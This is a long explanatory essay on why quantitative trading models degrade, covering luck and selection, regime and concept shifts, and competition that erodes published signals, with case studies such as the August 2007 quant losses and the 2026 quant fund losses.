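A strict benchmark also rejects strategies that work. Suppose a strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0, and its owner tests it on five years of data as one of 100 independent trials whose Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.45. The benchmark is 1.13, and the strategy needs a measured ratio of 1.87 to reach a deflated ratio of 0.95, which would happen about 3% of the time. If the owner had tested nothing else, the strategy would need a measured ratio of only 0.74 and would pass 72% of the time.

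The deflated Sharpe ratio is stricter than its pass mark suggests. In this example, a strategy must reach 1.87 to pass, which is 1.645 standard errors above the average best result from 100 worthless strategies. The best of 100 worthless strategies would reach 1.87 only about 0.15% of the time, not 5%. A more direct test sets the bar at 1.47, which the best of 100 worthless strategies would exceed 5% of the time. A strategy with a true ratio of 1.0 would clear that bar about 15% of the time.

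The strategy GPT-4.1 found looks better on the direct test. The best of 102 independent worthless strategies with a dispersion of 0.48 would reach 1.69 only about 2% of the time. The later record is inconclusive, because the 95% confidence interval around 0.18 runs from −0.80 to 1.14. Gençay says that failing to certify a strategy does not show it has no edge.

In the follow-up study, Gençay moved the luck benchmark inside the search, so that the program accepted a strategy only if it beat the benchmark for the trials so far. Of 37 such searches, 36 reported no discovery. The other accepted a strategy that later had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with an interval that included zero. Searches without the benchmark reported a strategy every time, and none of their later results were distinguishable from zero either. Gençay planted no real edge in the data, so the study can't measure how often the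 benchmark would reject one.

### Drops that come years later

Selection inflates only the results used to choose the strategy, so performance should drop as soon as the strategy is tested on new data. A feature that leaks future data inflates every backtest, including the holdout, so the drop should come when live trading starts. A language model that remembers past events should lose that advantage at its training cutoff. None of these problems explains why a model would trade profitably for years and then stop, unless the good years were luck. Luck can be hard to rule out, since a live Sharpe ratio of 0.6 over five years is only 1.3 standard errors above zero.

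Selection can also happen again after the backtest. *Pseudo-Mathematics* points out that large fund companies close their worst funds, which leaves investors looking at the survivors. If 1,000 worthless strategies trade real money for five years, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5 on average. Its manager can truthfully call those returns out-of-sample, but they become in-sample when an investor uses them to choose the strategy. That investor should expect worse performance after investing.

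## Second explanation: the market's behaviour changed

A model whose edge is real, and not a result of luck or leakage, can still fail because the market stops behaving as it did in the training data. This can happen in two ways. In a mix change, each regime keeps its own rules, but the market spends more time in some and less in others. A model that works in calm markets and fails in crises will do worse in a period with more crisis days. In a rule change, also called concept shift, the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes.

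Old data remain useful after a mix change because they still describe each regime correctly. After a rule change, adding more old data only gives a more precise estimate of a relationship that no longer holds.

### When the mix of regimes changes

Poudel derives the exact cost of a mix change. Suppose that a share π of the training days are crisis days, and that a model predicts the wrong direction on a share R₀ of calm days and R₁ of crisis days. Its average error over the training period is (1 − π)R₀ + πR₁. If the crisis share in the later period is π′ and the error in each regime stays the same, the later error is (1 − π′)R₀ + π′R₁. Subtracting the first from the second leaves (π − π′)R₀ + (π′ − π)R₁, so

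Rise in error = (π′ − π) × (R₁ − R₀)

For example, a model might be wrong on 47% of calm days and 56% of crisis days. If 5% of the training days are crisis days, its average error is 47.45%. If the crisis share then rises to 30%, the error rises to 49.7%. The increase of 2.25 percentage points is the change in crisis share (25 points) times the difference in error (9 points). A trader who bets once a day on moves of 1% and pays 0.05% a trade breaks even at an error of 47.5%. This model would therefore go from roughly breaking even to losing about 11% a year, although nothing about calm days or crisis days has changed.

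The rise is zero if the share of crisis days stays the same, or if the model is equally good in both regimes. It is negative if the later period has fewer crisis days than the training data, so a model's results can also improve for reasons unrelated to its quality.

When the error differs more between regimes, the average can change much more. *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of ICT's Accumulation-Manipulation-Distribution (AMD) Model* (2026) tests a trading pattern in Nasdaq-100 futures. Its bullish signal was right on 61.6% of 112 uptrend days and 29.6% of 71 downtrend days. At those rates, the signal would be right 55% of the time if there were four uptrend days for every downtrend day, and 36% of the time if the proportions were reversed.

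A change in the mix of regimes can look like a change in the rules if the model's inputs do not reveal which regime the market is in. When the mix changes, the same inputs then lead to different average outcomes, even though the rules within each regime have stayed the same.

### Poudel's test on stock indices

Poudel tested the idea on ten stock indices from North America, Europe and Asia, using data from 2000 to 2025. In each of 84 rounds, Poudel trained five kinds of model on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, then tested them on the following two years. A hidden-state model used each day's return and the volatility of the past 20 days to label that day calm or crisis.

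For each round, Poudel computed a penalty that does not depend on any one model's errors. The penalty is the change in crisis share multiplied by a score from 0 to 1 for how easily a classifier can tell calm days from crisis days. The rank correlation of 0.73 mentioned earlier (95% interval 0.635 to 0.801) is between the size of the gap in error and this penalty, calculated with the crisis share that actually occurred. The correlation was positive for all ten indices, from 0.372 for the Dow Jones to 0.949 for the EURO STOXX 50.

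The test supports the theory less than this suggests. Poudel averaged each model's errors on calm and crisis days in the later period twice, weighted first by the old crisis share and then by the new one. The "gap" is the difference between these two averages, not later error minus training error. It therefore leaves out overfitting and rule changes, and it equals the formula above by construction.

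Both the penalty and the gap also have the change in crisis share as a factor. The penalty's other factor stayed near 0.93 across rounds (standard deviation 0.02). Even if the change in crisis share and the difference in error were unrelated, the rank correlation would be about 0.7 if they varied by similar proportions. The test is consistent with mix changes causing real drops, but it can't measure how much of a typical drop they cause.

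The version that uses training data alone had a correlation of only 0.084. It replaces the later crisis share with the estimated chance that a calm day turns into a crisis day, which is a poor substitute. If that chance is 2% and a crisis day has an 8% chance of turning calm, the expected crisis share over the next two years is nearly 20% rather than 2%.

Using the better forecast would not have helped much. The expected share of crisis days over two years is close to the long-run share, and a long training period already contains roughly that share, so the forecast would nearly always be for little change. The gaps arise when a period has unusually many or few crisis days, and eight years of data contain too few crises to predict that. Poudel's conclusion that the timing of crises is the main obstacle therefore seems right.

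### When the rules change

Poudel also proves a limit for models trained only on calm data. Imagine two possible markets that behave identically in calm periods. In a crisis, some unfamiliar combination of inputs appears, which is followed by a rise in one market and a fall in the other. The calm training data are the same in both, so no training method can tell which market it is in, and the safest prediction is a coin flip. If the unfamiliar conditions occur on 12% of days in the later period, the model is wrong on 6% of all days when a better-informed model would have been right. More calm data would not reduce this. (Real outcomes are never fully predictable, so the actual loss would be smaller.)

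When a relationship the model has learned reverses, its predictions become systematically wrong, which is worse than the guesses it makes on unfamiliar inputs. The relationship between stocks and bonds can reverse in this way. *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (2026) summarises research finding that their returns are negatively correlated when shocks to economic growth dominate and positively correlated when inflation shocks do. If growth weakens, investors expect lower profits, so stocks fall, but they also expect interest rate cuts, so bonds rise. If inflation jumps, they expect higher rates, which lower the value of both. The ECB's *Cross-asset correlations in a more inflationary environment and challenges for diversification strategies* adds that supply shocks can also push both down, because they reduce output and the dividends investors expect.

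From 2000 until around the end of 2019, stocks and bonds tended to offset each other, but since then they have tended to fall together in sharp selloffs, according to *Stock-Bond Diversification Offers Less Protection From Market Selloffs* (Adrian, Kramer and Malik, 2026), an analysis for the International Monetary Fund. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (Alankar, Maymin and colleagues, 2026) measured the stock-bond correlation over rolling windows of 126 trading days. It averaged about −0.11 between 2003 and 2026 but reached +0.52 in 2022.

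Suppose, for example, that bonds react to economic news a few minutes before stocks, and a model predicts the stock move from the bond move. Stock moves have a standard deviation of 1%, bond moves 0.5%, and their correlation in the training data is −0.3. The best linear prediction multiplies the bond move by the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations, so the model learns to multiply it by −0.6. If both moves follow a normal distribution, the model predicts the direction of the stock move correctly about 60% of the time.

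If the correlation then changes to +0.5, the correct multiplier is +1.0. When bonds rise by 0.5%, the model predicts a 0.3% fall in stocks, but the average outcome is a 0.5% rise. The model is now right only 33% of the time. Ten more years of data from before the change would bring its multiplier closer to −0.6.

The change also affects models that estimate risk. For example, a fund might split its risk equally between stocks and bonds and borrow to reach a target volatility. If it assumes a correlation of −0.3 and the true figure is +0.5, its volatility will be 46% above the target. Adrian and colleagues warn that funds that borrow based on the old correlation could have to sell assets quickly in a downturn.

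Researchers disagree about when the stock-bond correlation changed sign. *When bonds stop hedging equities*, a July 2026 report from the insurer Allianz, says the correlation has been positive since mid-2022 and puts it at +0.77. But *Stock bond correlation will become positive again in 2026*, published by the consultancy Oxford Economics in October 2025, says it had recently fallen from highly positive to negative. *Trade uncertainty impact on stock-bond correlations* (2026) finds a correlation of around 0.6 in the days after the US announced more tariffs on China in May 2019, several months before Adrian and colleagues' turning point. These measures use different windows and data, so a regime's dates depend partly on the measure.

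Whether this counts as a mix change or a rule change depends on the training data. For a model trained only on 2000–2019, it was a rule change. But US stocks and bonds also tended to move together for much of the 1970s and 1980s, so a model trained on fifty years of data, with inflation among its inputs, could have learned both relationships. In that case, 2022 would have been a mix change.

Rules can also change within the stock market, which may be why Sanderink's ranker lost its skill in 2024. *When Alpha Breaks* (2026) describes a similar failure in more detail. Its model relied on the same three momentum and volume features in every period, but in 2024 those features stopped identifying the best-performing stocks. Using the same features throughout only shows that the model did not change, and a ranker whose earlier success was partly luck could have shown the same pattern.

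### A stress signal that reversed

Mazumder and Mazumder (2026), in *Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress*, report a more extreme reversal. Their classifier uses 500-day windows of S&P 500 returns. It turns each window into a cloud of points, where a point's four coordinates are returns 13 trading days apart. It then joins points that are close together and counts the loops this creates. More loops are meant to indicate more stress. (The paper is mainly about counting loops on quantum computers, but this experiment used ordinary ones.)

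A window counts as stressed if it is associated with a fall of more than 10% within 90 days. The first data set has 190 windows, of which 37 are stressed. Mazumder and Mazumder set the alarm threshold using the 126 windows that start in 2003–2006 and tested it on the 64 that start later, including 10 stressed ones. They then tested the same threshold on the 2020 COVID crash and the 2022 fall in stocks, when interest rates were rising.

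| Period | AUROC | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of stressed windows caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, windows starting 2003–2006 | 0.943 | 87% | 74% |
| Test, 2007–2010 | 0.818 | 28% | 100% |
| 2020 | 0.009 | 0% | 0% |
| 2022 | 0.515 | 33% | 8% |

An AUROC of 0.009 is much worse than the 0.5 of a signal with no skill. With 10 stressed windows and 22 calm ones, for example, a score of 0.009 would mean that only two of the 220 pairs were in the right order. In 2020, the stressed windows almost always had fewer loops than the calm ones. Moving the alarm threshold could not fix this. The reversed signal would have scored 0.991, but nobody could have known in advance to reverse it.

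Mazumder and Mazumder offer two explanations. The 2008 crisis built up slowly while the 2020 crash was a sudden shock from outside the market, and loops may appear only in crises that build up slowly. That would be a genuine rule change. The other possibility is a flaw in the measurement. They chose the distance at which the method joins points using data from the 2008 period, and that distance may not suit a market with different volatility.

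The sample can't settle the matter because successive windows share 492 of their 500 days, so the ten stressed test windows may amount to one or two independent events. When all the stressed windows come from a single crash, a slowly changing loop count can easily score close to 0 or 1. For example, if the count happens to be falling when the crash arrives, nearly every pair will be in the wrong order. The periods used for 2020 and 2022 also contain only about 400 and 375 trading days, so the windows must be shorter than 500 days or include earlier data. Shorter windows have fewer points, which could change the number of loops.

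The 0.818 is also less of a success than it appears. Windows that start in 2006 run into 2008, so the training data already include the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008. The 2007–2010 test therefore shows that the signal worked within one crisis, and there is little evidence that it worked at other times.

### Changing language in financial text

Models that read text face shifts in language as well as in markets. Guo, Hu and Yang ran the most direct test in *Predict the Future from the Past* (2023), using 418,893 posts from 2014 to 2016 that users of StockTwits, a social network for investors, had labelled bullish or bearish. For each month, they trained models on posts up to that month, then compared the models' F1 scores on held-out posts from the same month and on posts from the next month.

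Every model they trained did worse on the next month, with average drops of 1.0 to 5.6 points. BERT, a language model that they trained further on each month's posts, fell from 72.5 to 67.8. The drop was larger for bearish posts, which were less common. (GPT-3.5, which they only prompted with two examples, did not drop, but its training data covered the same years.)

Guo and colleagues also measured how much words changed in meaning, by comparing the share of posts containing each word that were bullish in one month with the share in the next. This measures rule change almost directly. Months with larger changes had larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.39 for BERT and 0.35 for a similar model, RoBERTa. A third model's correlation of 0.28 was not statistically significant.

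One cause is that models learn from words that have no fixed sentiment. The 30 most important words for a simple classifier included "caterpillar" and "kellogg", both company names. If most posts about Caterpillar are bullish one month, the model learns to associate the name with bullish posts, and it makes errors when opinion of the company changes. But the labels reflect what users said about stocks, so these results do not measure how much a trading strategy would lose.

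Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Semantic Shift in Financial NLP*, studied news about 110 large US companies in four periods: before COVID, the COVID crash, the recovery and the interest rate rises of 2022. They measured how much word frequencies differed between periods with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the frequencies are identical. The COVID crash and the rate rises differed most, with a divergence of 0.24 or 0.27 (the paper gives both).

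Changes in language could reflect different events, so the researchers also compared articles about the same kind of event, company earnings. The average distance between the articles' numerical representations was about 0.9 within a period and 1.8 between periods. Journalists therefore seem to have described similar events differently, though earnings news itself is also different in a pandemic.

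The link to forecasting is weaker. Each model was trained on the start of a period and tested on the end of it, so the study does not show how a model from one period does in the next. In the COVID period, a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that took the text as input predicted the next day's return with a mean squared error of 40.95, compared with 3.74 for an LSTM. These correspond to typical errors of 6.4 and 1.9 percentage points. The test articles probably come mostly from March 2020, when large companies' shares often moved by more than 5% a day, so the transformer's error is unsurprising, but the LSTM's low error is harder to explain.

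### Reasons to doubt a regime change

One objection is that researchers name regimes after the fact. Hidden-state models make this easy to miss because their estimate for a given day can change once later data arrive. Suppose calm days have a standard deviation of 0.8% and crisis days 2.5%, with the switching chances of 2% and 8% used above, and that yesterday's probability of a crisis was 10%. Before the market opens, today's probability is 11%. If the market falls by 2% today, the probability rises to about 40%. If it falls by another 2% tomorrow, the model revises today's probability to 75%. A chart drawn later would show today as a crisis day, even though the model gave a trader today a probability of only about 40%.

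*Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* (2026) calls the regime estimate available on the day "filtered" and the one that uses later data "smoothed". It warns that even filtered estimates leak future information if the researcher fitted the volatilities and the probabilities of switching regimes to the whole history. *Anchored Identification of Market Regimes for Dynamic Asset Allocation* (2026) avoids this by refitting its models each month on past data only, which gave 436 monthly classifications from 1990 to 2026. A regime-change explanation is much more convincing if its regime labels are made this way.

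Another objection is that a large enough sample will show a statistically significant difference between almost any two years. With 500 stocks and 250 trading days, each year has 125,000 returns. If these were independent, a difference in average return of just 0.01 standard deviations would be significant (*p* = 0.01), though it could be far too small to affect a model. A significant result shows that the data changed, but not that the change caused the model's losses.

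Finally, people can blame a regime change for the failure of a model that never worked. If someone splits ten years of a worthless strategy's returns into one-year regimes, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5 on average and the worst about −1.5. They can usually find something that was different about the bad years.

The futures signal discussed above may be an example. In uptrends, the market rose after 61.6% of bullish signals, while bearish signals were wrong 75.2% of the time. If a wrong bearish call means the market rose, it rose more often after bearish signals than after bullish ones. In downtrends, it rose after 29.6% of bullish signals and 29.2% of bearish ones. The hit rate depended heavily on the regime, but the signal seems to have provided no information beyond the trend itself.

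### Evidence that would separate the cases

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure how much of a model's drop in performance comes from each kind of change. They train a classifier to tell old examples from new ones using only the inputs, then give more weight to the examples it can't tell apart, which are common to both periods. This weighting gives the old and new data the same distribution of inputs, so any remaining difference in the model's error must come from a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. The rest of the drop comes from the inputs, either because difficult cases became more common or because the new data contain cases that were rare or absent in training.

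Suppose the share of crisis days rises from 5% to 30%, as before, but the model's error on calm days also rises, from 47% to 49%. The error on crisis days stays at 56%. The total error rises by 3.65 points, from 47.45% to 51.1%. With Cai and colleagues' weighting, calm days make up 90% of the shared data, so the rule change accounts for 1.8 points (90% of the 2-point rise on calm days). The change in the mix of days accounts for the other 1.8 or so. A builder who looked only at the total might have blamed the extra crisis days for the whole increase.

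Such precision needs a lot of data. With one index and one year of later data, the error on calm days has a standard error of nearly 4 points, which is too large to detect the 2-point rise. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 14 years. A model that scores hundreds of stocks a day would need less time.

Some simpler checks also help:

| Check | The edge was never real | The mix changed | The rules changed |
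|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a same-period holdout, used once | Near chance, unless data leaked | Good | Good |
| Later error within each regime | Near chance | About the same as in the holdout | Higher in at least one regime |
| Score when the old regime returns | Near chance | Recovers | Recovers only if the old rules return too |
| New model trained on later data with the same inputs | Near chance | About as good as the old model in each regime | Better than the old model, perhaps with opposite signs |

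Predicting the failure in advance helps even more. In 2019, the builder of a model that relied on bonds offsetting stocks could have written that it would fail if the six-month correlation between the two rose well above zero. Losses in 2022 would then have been strong evidence that the market's behaviour had changed. The same explanation is less convincing when someone first offers it in 2023.

If a new model trained on later data finds no edge either, and the old model did well on a clean holdout, the relationship probably existed and then disappeared. The last check doesn't show why, since the economy may have changed or other traders may have found the signal and traded on it until no profit was left.

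## Third explanation: other traders removed the edge

A real signal can stop being profitable even if the economy hasn't changed. When funds expect a stock to rise tomorrow, they buy it today, which raises today's price and leaves less of a rise for tomorrow. *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* (Timmermann and Granger, 2002) argues that stable patterns in returns are therefore unlikely to last, and that they "self-destruct" once many investors find them.

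In the model's data, this looks like any other concept shift, because the same inputs now lead to smaller returns. But the cause is competition rather than an outside event such as a jump in inflation, so the most profitable and best-known signals should weaken the most.

### How competition uses up a signal

Suppose a signal predicts that a stock's price will end tomorrow 0.20% above today's, on average. Trading costs 0.05%, leaving 0.15%, and every $10 million of buying pushes today's price up by 0.02%. If only one fund knows the signal, it makes the most money by buying $37.5 million of the stock. That raises the price by 0.075% and leaves a profit of 0.075%, or about $28,000.

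If *N* funds know the signal, and each chooses its best order given what the others buy, the result is

Profit left per dollar traded = 0.15% / (*N* + 1)

The profit is 0.03% with four funds and 0.015% with nine. Each of the nine funds earns about $1,100, which is 1/25 of what the first fund earned when it was the only one.

Competition stops shrinking the pattern once the remaining move no longer covers the costs, so part of it survives. With nine funds, the stock still tends to rise by 0.065% tomorrow, and a classifier would still have an AUROC above 0.5. This may be why the ten-second cryptocurrency forecasts described earlier could persist. They were worth only about a twentieth of the fees, so nobody had a reason to trade on them.

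In *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, Lo (2004) describes markets in terms of evolution, with investors competing and adapting. In a Morningstar interview, *Evolving into better investors*, he says profit opportunities can last for a while but competition eventually removes them. By the same reasoning, an edge could return if enough competitors lost money and left.

Timmermann (2008) tested a set of forecasting models on US stock returns in *Elusive return predictability*. The models did poorly most of the time, with short periods of modest success. This pattern roughly fits the explanation that other traders removed the edge, but a few good periods would also occur by chance, and the end of a good period doesn't show that other traders caused it.

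### Returns before and after publication

Academic journals provide a better test because many investors learn about a signal on a known date, when it is published. These dates differ between signals, so a single change in the economy can't easily explain why each one weakened after its own publication.

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) collected 97 predictors of stock returns, such as momentum and company size, from 80 peer-reviewed studies. They included only predictors that use public data. For most predictors, they built a test portfolio by buying the fifth of stocks that should do best according to the original study and shorting the fifth that should do worst. Their data ended in 2013.

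| Period | Average length | Average return per month |
|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

These averages are 31% and 55% below the in-sample return. The better-known figures, 26% and 58%, come from a regression that compares each predictor's later returns with its own earlier ones.

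McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper bound on the effect of selection. The whole effect of selection should show up as soon as the sample ends, but some investors probably read the working papers and started trading early, which would also have lowered returns between the end of the sample and publication.

Selection can't explain the further fall of 32 percentage points after publication, because the original researchers used neither of the later periods to find the signal. McLean and Pontiff attribute this fall to investors who learned of the signal from the publication and traded on it. The 32 points are a lower bound on the effect of informed trading, because some of it may already be included in the earlier 26% fall.

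Both bounds are imprecise. The 26% fall has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 52%, though the difference between the two falls is statistically significant (*p* = 0.024). The estimates also depend on how the analysis handles general trends, such as falling trading costs. When McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor only with the others in the same month, the falls were 31% and 53%, so the extra fall after publication shrank from 32 percentage points to 22.

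Other data suggest that investors traded on the papers. Trading volume in the stocks concerned rose by 18.7% after publication. Short sellers also bet more heavily against the stocks that the predictors ranked worst. Short interest, the share of a company's stock that investors have sold short, was 0.14 percentage points higher in those stocks than in the favoured ones during the original sample periods, and about 0.46 points higher after publication.

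Before publication, a predictor's returns moved with those of other unpublished predictors and not with those of published ones. After publication, they moved with the returns of other published predictors instead, as one would expect if the same funds were trading many published signals at once.

McLean and Pontiff also found that returns fell more for predictors with higher in-sample returns. They attributed this to traders pursuing the most profitable signals. However, selection would have the same effect, because luck inflates the best results most.

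### Disputes about the cause

*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) uses the timing of the decline to separate selection from a real fall in expected returns. Trailing three-year average returns were about 25% lower three years after the original samples ended, 40% lower after five years and 50% lower after ten. Selection should have its full effect within months, so it can't explain a decline that continues for a decade. By the paper's estimate, selection accounts for about half of the first 25%, or roughly 12 points of the 50% decline, and the other 38 points are a real fall in expected returns.

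The later part of this decline is stronger evidence than the early part. A three-year average taken one year after the sample ends still includes two years of in-sample returns, so it would fall gradually even if the true drop were immediate.

*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) reports that returns on signals with a risk-based explanation fell at least as much after the sample period as returns on other signals. The average fall was 42%. This is harder to explain by informed trading, because if a signal earns money because it involves taking risk, investors have no reason to trade the profit away when they read about it. Perhaps the risk explanations were wrong and these signals were ordinary mispricing. Otherwise, something besides informed trading must have lowered the returns.

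*Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) tests 11 possible predictors of how much the Sharpe ratios of 72 stock signals fell. Four of the predictors relate to arbitrage and six to overfitting. The best predictor was the year of publication, which explained 30% of the variation. The fall was 5 percentage points larger for each later year of publication. Recent signals may do worse because more traders are ready to copy them, or because researchers have searched the same data for longer.

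In *Anomalies Across the Globe* (2020), Jacobs and Müller tested 241 signals in 39 countries and found a reliable fall in returns after publication only in the US. Investors elsewhere could read the same journals, so publication alone was not enough to remove the edge. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading kept arbitrageurs out of other markets.

The signals that survive also tend to be hard to trade. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) reports that the median signal earned about 0.48% a month across all stocks up to 2005, and about 0.07% a month in large stocks after 2005. This comparison overstates the decline over time because it changes both the period and the type of stock. It does describe what large funds face, since they can't trade much in small companies.

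The size of the fall therefore doesn't show how much of it traders caused. I put more weight on the changes in volume, short selling and correlations, because selection doesn't explain them.

### Sudden unwinding

Unlike the decline described so far, which takes years and is permanent, an unwinding takes days and can reverse just as quickly. It starts when a fund has to raise cash, so it sells what it owns and buys back what it has shorted. This lowers the prices of the stocks its model ranks highest and raises the prices of those it ranks lowest, so every fund with similar positions loses money. Some of these funds then reach their own risk limits and do the same. Once the selling stops, prices tend to move back.

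A model can therefore lose heavily in an unwinding even if its long-run signal is intact. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, illustrate this with a deliberately meaningless strategy that buys stocks with odd identification numbers and shorts those with even ones. If many funds held that portfolio and a large one closed its positions quickly, they would all lose money, and the loss would not be evidence about the signal's quality.

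### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful quantitative stock funds in the US suffered record losses. The funds did not disclose their positions, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy that resembled theirs. Each day, it bought the stocks that had done worse than average the day before and shorted those that had done better, betting that the moves would partly reverse.

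This strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, had already fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.44% in 2000 and 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline partly to competition, but also to lower volatility and changes in how exchanges work.

The slow decay made a sudden loss more dangerous, because funds could borrow more to keep their returns up. By 2007, a fund needed total positions of about nine times its capital to match the strategy's 1998 return, up from twice its capital in 1998. The table shows the simulated returns with positions of two and eight times capital.

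| Date in 2007 | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

At 8:1 leverage, the strategy lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. Khandani and Lo report a loss of 1.72% for the whole week by adding up the daily returns, but compounding them gives a loss of about 5.5%. A fund that sold everything at Thursday's close would have missed the rebound and lost about 24%.

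Khandani and Lo think a large fund or bank trading desk had to sell its stocks quickly, possibly to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. The S&P 500 rose on 7 and 8 August, so a general fall in the market can't explain the first losses. The rebound on 10 August also supports their explanation, because prices probably wouldn't have recovered so quickly if the strategy's underlying relationship had broken down.

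Khandani and Lo's follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), used data on individual trades and simulated portfolios based on five common signals, including momentum and the ratio of book value to market price. The unwinding seems to have started earlier, in July, with bursts on the mornings of 1 and 6 August, and continued until the end of the year. From 8 August, firms that normally buy when others sell also appear to have withdrawn, which made the price moves larger.

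All of this evidence is indirect. Khandani and Lo had no data on the funds' holdings, did not identify the first seller, and urged readers to be sceptical.

### The quantitative fund losses of 2026

In October 2026, shares in AI-related companies fell sharply and many quantitative funds lost money. Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that all six long-only Chinese quantitative strategies tracked by China Merchants Futures lost more than 10% that month. Market-neutral strategies, which use short positions to offset market moves, lost 3% to 5%.

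Most of the long-only strategies' loss came from the market's fall. Funds that track the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 11% during the index's worst month in more than a decade. All six strategies did worse than their benchmarks, but the largest shortfall was 4.4 percentage points. Strategies linked to the CSI 2000, an index of smaller companies, were still 18.5 percentage points ahead of that index for the year.

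Crowding is a plausible cause of the shortfalls and the market-neutral losses. *Chinese Hedge Funds Suffered Double-Digit Losses in October's AI Selloff* (2026) reports that the assets of Chinese quantitative funds had more than doubled in under a year to over 2.6 trillion yuan. But it also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that China-focused stock pickers lost 11% in October, so the losses were not limited to funds that rely on models.

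Goldman Sachs, which lends to hedge funds and processes their trades, also reported that global systematic funds, which trade by rules or models, lost roughly 1% on 15 October (AsiaOne, *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week*, 2026). Funds run by stock pickers and funds that combine several strategies also fell more than 0.8% that day. All three groups had fallen that much on the same day twice before in 2026, but never between the COVID crash and the end of 2025. On 22 October each group lost more than 1%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst daily losses since Covid as tech rout deepens*.

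Some of the selling in the following weeks did not depend on forecasts. A volatility-control fund adjusts its holdings to keep its risk steady, typically by dividing a target volatility by the market's recent volatility to set the share of its money in stocks. With a target of 10%, it holds 80% of its money in stocks when volatility is 12.5%, and 40% when volatility doubles to 25%. When volatility rises, funds using similar formulas sell at the same time, even if they disagree about where the market is going. They had sold about $400 billion of stocks since mid-October, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*, published on 25 November.

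Fund losses do not show whether a model's predictions got worse. A market-neutral fund can lose 4% in a month because its forecasts failed, because other funds sold the same stocks, or because its short positions poorly matched what it owned. Telling these causes apart requires the model's daily forecasts and the returns that followed, which funds rarely publish.

The public forecasts from Chalvatzis's neural networks, described earlier, had already lost most of their skill in the second half of 2025, well before the October losses. They were five-minute forecasts for US stocks, so they can't explain what happened to Chinese funds, but they show that forecasts can lose skill at a different time than funds lose money.

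### Do similar models trade alike?

Funds can end up with the same positions without copying each other. Khandani and Lo point out that quantitative funds used the same historical data, which led them to the same patterns, and often measured risk with the same commercial software. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) extends the argument to modern models. Two funds may use very different neural networks, but if both learn from similar prices and company filings, they may buy and sell the same stocks at the same time.

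*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models how slow decay could speed up as more institutions trade on similar AI signals. Without AI, a signal in the model loses 1.2% of its strength a month, which halves it in about 58 months. If that rate doubled, for example, the signal would halve in about 29 months. The baseline rate comes from McLean and Pontiff's data, but the effect of AI is an assumption, so the model can't show that decay has accelerated.

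Experiments with language models give mixed results. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a test in which Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a classic herding experiment, where each trader has a private signal and can see what others did. The models followed their own signal 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals.

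This shows the models were less likely to imitate others, but traders who never imitate can still act alike if their private signals come from the same data. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. The formula used earlier for correlated bets gives an average correlation of about 0.68 for that result.

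In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the most advanced language models tended to make the same mistakes, and more capable models did so more often. Shared mistakes do not cancel out, so they can keep a price away from its true value. But for every family of models tested, prices came closer to the true value as more language models took part.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, reports that measures of herding exist but that none of the studies it reviewed had applied them to live trading by these systems. Returns that move together would not prove crowding, because funds can also lose money together when the whole market falls, so researchers would need to know what the funds held.

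## Do larger models degrade more?

All three explanations apply to models of any size, but many researchers expect large models to degrade most. A model with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can fit finer patterns, and in market data many fine patterns are noise or soon disappear. On this view, a model should have a few well-chosen inputs and a simple formula. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) argue the opposite in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. They forecast the US stock market with up to 12,000 parameters and as few as 12 months of training data, and report that trading results improve as they add parameters.

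### Twelve thousand features from fifteen predictors

The inputs are 15 monthly series from 1926 to 2020 that researchers have long used to predict the market, such as dividend yields, interest rates, inflation and last month's market return. To make new features, a program draws 15 random weights, multiplies each predictor by its weight and adds up the results. It then multiplies the sum by 2, a setting called the bandwidth, and takes the sine and cosine. Each draw gives two "random Fourier features", so 6,000 draws give 12,000. Training sets one coefficient per feature and leaves the random weights unchanged.

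Ridge regression chooses those coefficients by minimising the squared forecast error plus a penalty equal to a number *z* times the sum of the squared coefficients. A larger *z* shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Each month, the program trains on the latest 12, 60 or 120 months and forecasts the next month's return. It then takes a position in the market proportional to the forecast, selling short if the forecast is negative. Kelly and colleagues repeat the procedure 1,000 times with new random weights and average the results.

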